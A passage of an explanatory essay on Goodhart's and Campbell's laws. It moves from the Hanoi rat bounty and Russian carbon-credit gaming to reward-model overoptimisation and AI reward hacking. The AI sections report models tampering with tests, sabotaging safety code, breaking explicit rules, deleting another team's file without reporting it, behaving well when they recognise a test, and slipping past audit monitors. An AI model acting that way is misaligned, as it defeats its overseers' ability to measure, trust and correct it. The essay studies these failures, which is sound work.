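The daily totals can't show how many rats the campaign killed, because they are the metric that people were gaming. Far fewer rats may have died on the day 20,112 tails were counted. Neither interview estimates how many tails came from farms or from outside the city, so the bounty may have removed many rats before cheating undermined it. Vann regards the farms as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule. If he is right, there was also some misalignment, since some farmers may have wanted the campaign to fail regardless of the money, although the money alone would have been enough reason to farm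 rats.

### Waste gas and carbon credits

A more recent case includes measurements of what the agents did. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the Joint Implementation scheme let industrialised countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to one another. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined three projects at two Russian chemical sites that earned credits by destroying the waste gases HFC-23 and SF₆. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a coolant. SF₆ is used in electrical equipment, and some of the gas escapes when it is produced.

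A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying it earned 11,700 credits. In mid-2011, when the price of a credit was still above €10, those were worth more than €117,000. Credits could bring in more than it cost to make the coolant, so a plant could profit from making extra waste to destroy.

Two of the projects started under rules with safeguards against this. In June 2011 they switched to a new way of calculating their credits, which lacked these safeguards and was backdated to January 2010. Using the projects' own documents and monitoring data, Kollmuss and colleagues report that generation of both waste gases jumped from the second quarter of 2011 to levels never seen before at the plants. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, so higher sales can't explain it. They estimate the excess at 28–33 million credits, or 66–79% of all the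 credits the three projects received for periods without safeguards.

The comparison is persuasive because the same plants changed their behaviour when the rule changed, but it covers only two sites, both now named HaloPolymer, and some of the figures are strange. The third project, for SF₆ at the Perm site, never had safeguards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste there was 16.9% of useful output in 2008–2010, against 2% before. But the project was only drawn up in 2011–12 and claimed its credits retroactively. The plant may have made the extra waste in the hope of being paid for it later, or it may have reported waste it never produced. The other two projects sometimes reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, so either some had been in storage or the data were wrong.

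Either way, this was a normal cobra effect. The metric had a hidden cause, the amount of waste gas, which a plant had no reason to increase while the gas was worthless. The extra gas did little direct harm because the plants destroyed it. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the damage came from the countries that bought the credits, which allowed them to emit more based on reductions that had never happened.

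Auditors did not prevent it. One auditing firm confirmed the claim in the original project documents that the plants had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, and another confirmed the claim in the revised documents that they had destroyed none. HaloPolymer did not respond to questions from *Nature*. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss conceded that researchers could point to the timing but could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the criticism.

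By then, regulators had acted on similar evidence from the Clean Development Mechanism, the sister scheme for developing countries. Schneider's earlier *Perverse incentives under the CDM* had found that the scheme's plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market, and the mechanism revised its rules. However, a later study described in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* suggests that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out. If so, the total number of credits could be about right even if some plants were gaming the system.

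### How often does this happen?

The Hanoi and Russian plant cases show that cobra effects occur and how they happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often metrics fail, because people retell the failures. A bounty that had reduced the number of rats would probably have stayed unnoticed in the archive. Even Vann's 2003 article on the Hanoi rats attracted little notice until 2012, when the producers of *Freakonomics* called him looking for an example of perverse incentives, a concept he had never heard of. Economists and business journalists then began citing the article.

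*Performance Contracting in Education*, by the American research organisation RAND, counted nearly 100 school districts that had used contracts like Texarkana's. RAND observers who followed programmes in several cities, including Texarkana, thought the pupils were more self-reliant and more interested in learning than those in ordinary classes. These were impressions, and they don't excuse teaching the test, but people who tell the story rarely mention them.

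Such contracts have since returned. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Paying Vendors for Student Results* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of eight American districts, which found gains in three of the four programmes it analysed rigorously. The evaluators could not tell whether the contracts or the coaching that came with them had produced the gains. The center provides that coaching, so it has an interest in the result.

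Campbell named the American census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed "relatively immune to distortion". The census is a poor counterexample to his law because, by his own account, hardly anyone had used it for political decisions, and the law predicts that an unused indicator will stay accurate. The cost-of-living index is a better one, since he lists it among the indicators already used regularly in political decisions. He wanted researchers to study how the institutions behind such figures work, but did not explain what protected the index. One possibility is that those who would gain from a higher figure, such as workers whose wages rise with it, know exactly what the index measures but have almost no influence over the prices that go into it.

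## Evidence from AI: reward models, oversight and public rankings

A language model has far more influence over its metric than workers have over the cost-of-living index, because it writes the answers that developers judge it by. The developers' goal is helpful, honest answers, but people can't rate all the answers that training requires, so developers train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts human approval, and use its score as the metric.

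To train a reward model, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then adjust the model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual version, scores r_A and r_B translate into a prediction:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

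Whether a failure is adversarial depends on who is optimising and what their goal is. Applying Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 categories to AI takes some interpretation, because an adversary needs a goal of its own and people disagree about whether a model in training has one. On one view, training is a search that the developer runs, and a model that scores well by a trick is only a result of that search. On another, a model that works out how someone will grade it and acts accordingly is an agent, regardless of how it was produced.

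### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling involves no second agent, because the program that picks the answer has no aims and the language model is not trained on the choice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such selection can go before it does harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score.

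The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how fast the improvement wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 with about 150 answers to choose from and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

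Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length, and strong selection on the proxy then favors answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Regressional Goodhart can't produce the fall if true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, because a higher proxy score would still mean better answers on average.

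Errors in the metric alone can lower the goal if very large ones are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* builds on this result and distinguishes two forms of the effect, neither of which needs an adversary. The effect is weak if the goal's expected value stays below its maximum as the metric rises, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

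Gao and colleagues also trained language models on the proxy by reinforcement learning and found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the relationship might not hold for models that could. True quality can therefore fall while the score rises, even during training, without any agent exploiting the score, so showing that a failure is adversarial requires evidence about what the model was doing.

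More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a larger gold model. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K limits how far selection may move from the ordinary answers (the d² above), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Selecting harder raises K, but once K exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the ceiling. If the gain grew exactly as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

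Their experiments covered that range and fitted the predicted curve well. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They also used the gold score to find each peak. A developer does not have this score and must pay for new human judgements to find out when to stop.

### Training a model on the score

In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for a high score, hoping that this will produce good work. But the model can get a high score without doing the intended task. This has the form of a cobra effect, and in AI it is usually called reward hacking. For example, a model scored on whether its program passes some tests might make the tests report success without writing a working program.

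In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what else a model picks up when it learns to cheat in training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

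Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable didn't stop it from cheating, but reduced other misbehaviour by 75–90%, presumably because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule. The researchers had supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that again found that cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

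Some models cheat even though they recognise the rule against it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counted a model as cheating in cybersecurity tests if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. This behaviour is hard to describe as a measurement error and gives some support to treating these models as agents.

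In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

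| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread shows that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its cheating rate. Small gaps between models mean less, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A single scenario in which a model always cheated would add four points, more than the difference between Astra and Fable. It is also unclear from the rates why the models differ. Gray Swan counts deleting another team's file, which may be carelessness, together with tampering with a scorer,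 which is much closer to a cobra effect.

How often models cheat also depends on their circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Those agents could argue, as the Texarkana contractors did, that the regulator had asked them to pass the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A model's low rate of cheating when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

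### Behaving well because it is a test

A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. If it did so to protect its own aim, this would be adversarial misalignment, of which the treacherous turn is the extreme case. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

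A good score is less informative when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5% of the rest. Its measured rate is 1%, while its rate in ordinary use is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. Astra's 0.8% might reflect real honesty, recognition of the tests, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

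But recognising a test does not prove that a model has a hidden goal. Tests often look artificial, and a model trained on many texts about AI evaluations may recognise one and still behave as it would have anyway. Even if its behaviour does change, the cause may be safety training that made it especially careful with prompts resembling safety tests, without giving it a goal that passing them would serve. To show misalignment, researchers would need evidence that the model behaves worse on prompts it does not recognise as tests, and that this serves some consistent aim.

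### Companies and public measures

The companies that build AI models are clearly agents. The website Chatbot Arena ranks their models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

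Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This is best-of-n selection again, and the error is regressional, but here a company causes it on purpose. Chatbot Arena pays no one for a high rank, so adversarial misalignment seems to be the closer subtype.

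The paper also found unequal access to data. It estimated that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 29.7% between them. In its experiments, training on such data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Some of that gain could be a real improvement in answering the questions people ask, but it would still exaggerate how good a model is at anything else.

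The organisers disputed parts of the analysis. They said that they had published information about private testing since March 2024, that any company could submit more models, and that one company's choice to test more did not make the system unfair to others. They also saw no sense in listing scores for models the public couldn't use. This partly answers the complaint about fairness, but not the one about accuracy. Even if every company can publish the best of many attempts, a company can still improve its ranking by making more attempts.

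A proposal from OpenAI would give companies a reason to make a measure look worse. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress, in a post quoted at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

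In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but lists three drawbacks of using perplexity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details. One drawback is that a company could change its training to make perplexity worse without making the model weaker, and so escape the limit while giving up almost nothing. Another is that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning and so misses what that stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

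Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply and he sees a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could damage the process it was meant to make safer, as Campbell's law predicts.

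Such a limit would bind both companies, so neither is a neutral judge of it. However, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, also concludes that companies could game it. Its example is a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen et al. expect subtler ones, and some changes to training might be impossible to classify as either gaming or honest research.

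Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that holds up even if companies relabel their work, so they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let capability work escape the limit. They support the proposal despite the risk of gaming because they think people would notice flagrant cases and could improve the standard.

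### Checks that the optimiser can't see or influence

When a program merely picks the best-scoring answer, a developer can improve the results by selecting less aggressively and by fitting the reward model better, with more comparisons or a larger model. A better fit also helps when a model or a company is optimising for a high score, but they can still look for the remaining errors, so the regulator also needs a check that they can neither see nor influence.

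Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This prevents a model from learning the answers, but not from detecting that it is being tested. Chatbot Arena's votes come from outsiders, but that doesn't protect the ranking if a company can see its scores before choosing which to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends barring companies from withdrawing scores and limiting how many versions they can test privately.

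Checking how a model reached its answer can reveal cheating that the score doesn't show. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A list of prohibited behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's computer systems. Cheating increased in four models, but each model attempted each task only once per instruction, so those increases may be due to chance.

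Audits can also miss cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm the cases of cheating that its transcript review found, but warns that the review may have overlooked others. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads each run can miss cheating. According to The Decoder, AISI also expects that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If a developer trained a model to satisfy the monitor, the monitor's verdict would become another score for the model to optimise.

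Rejecting a cheat may also fail to stop other agents from copying it if they have already seen it or if it stays in the shared record. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.
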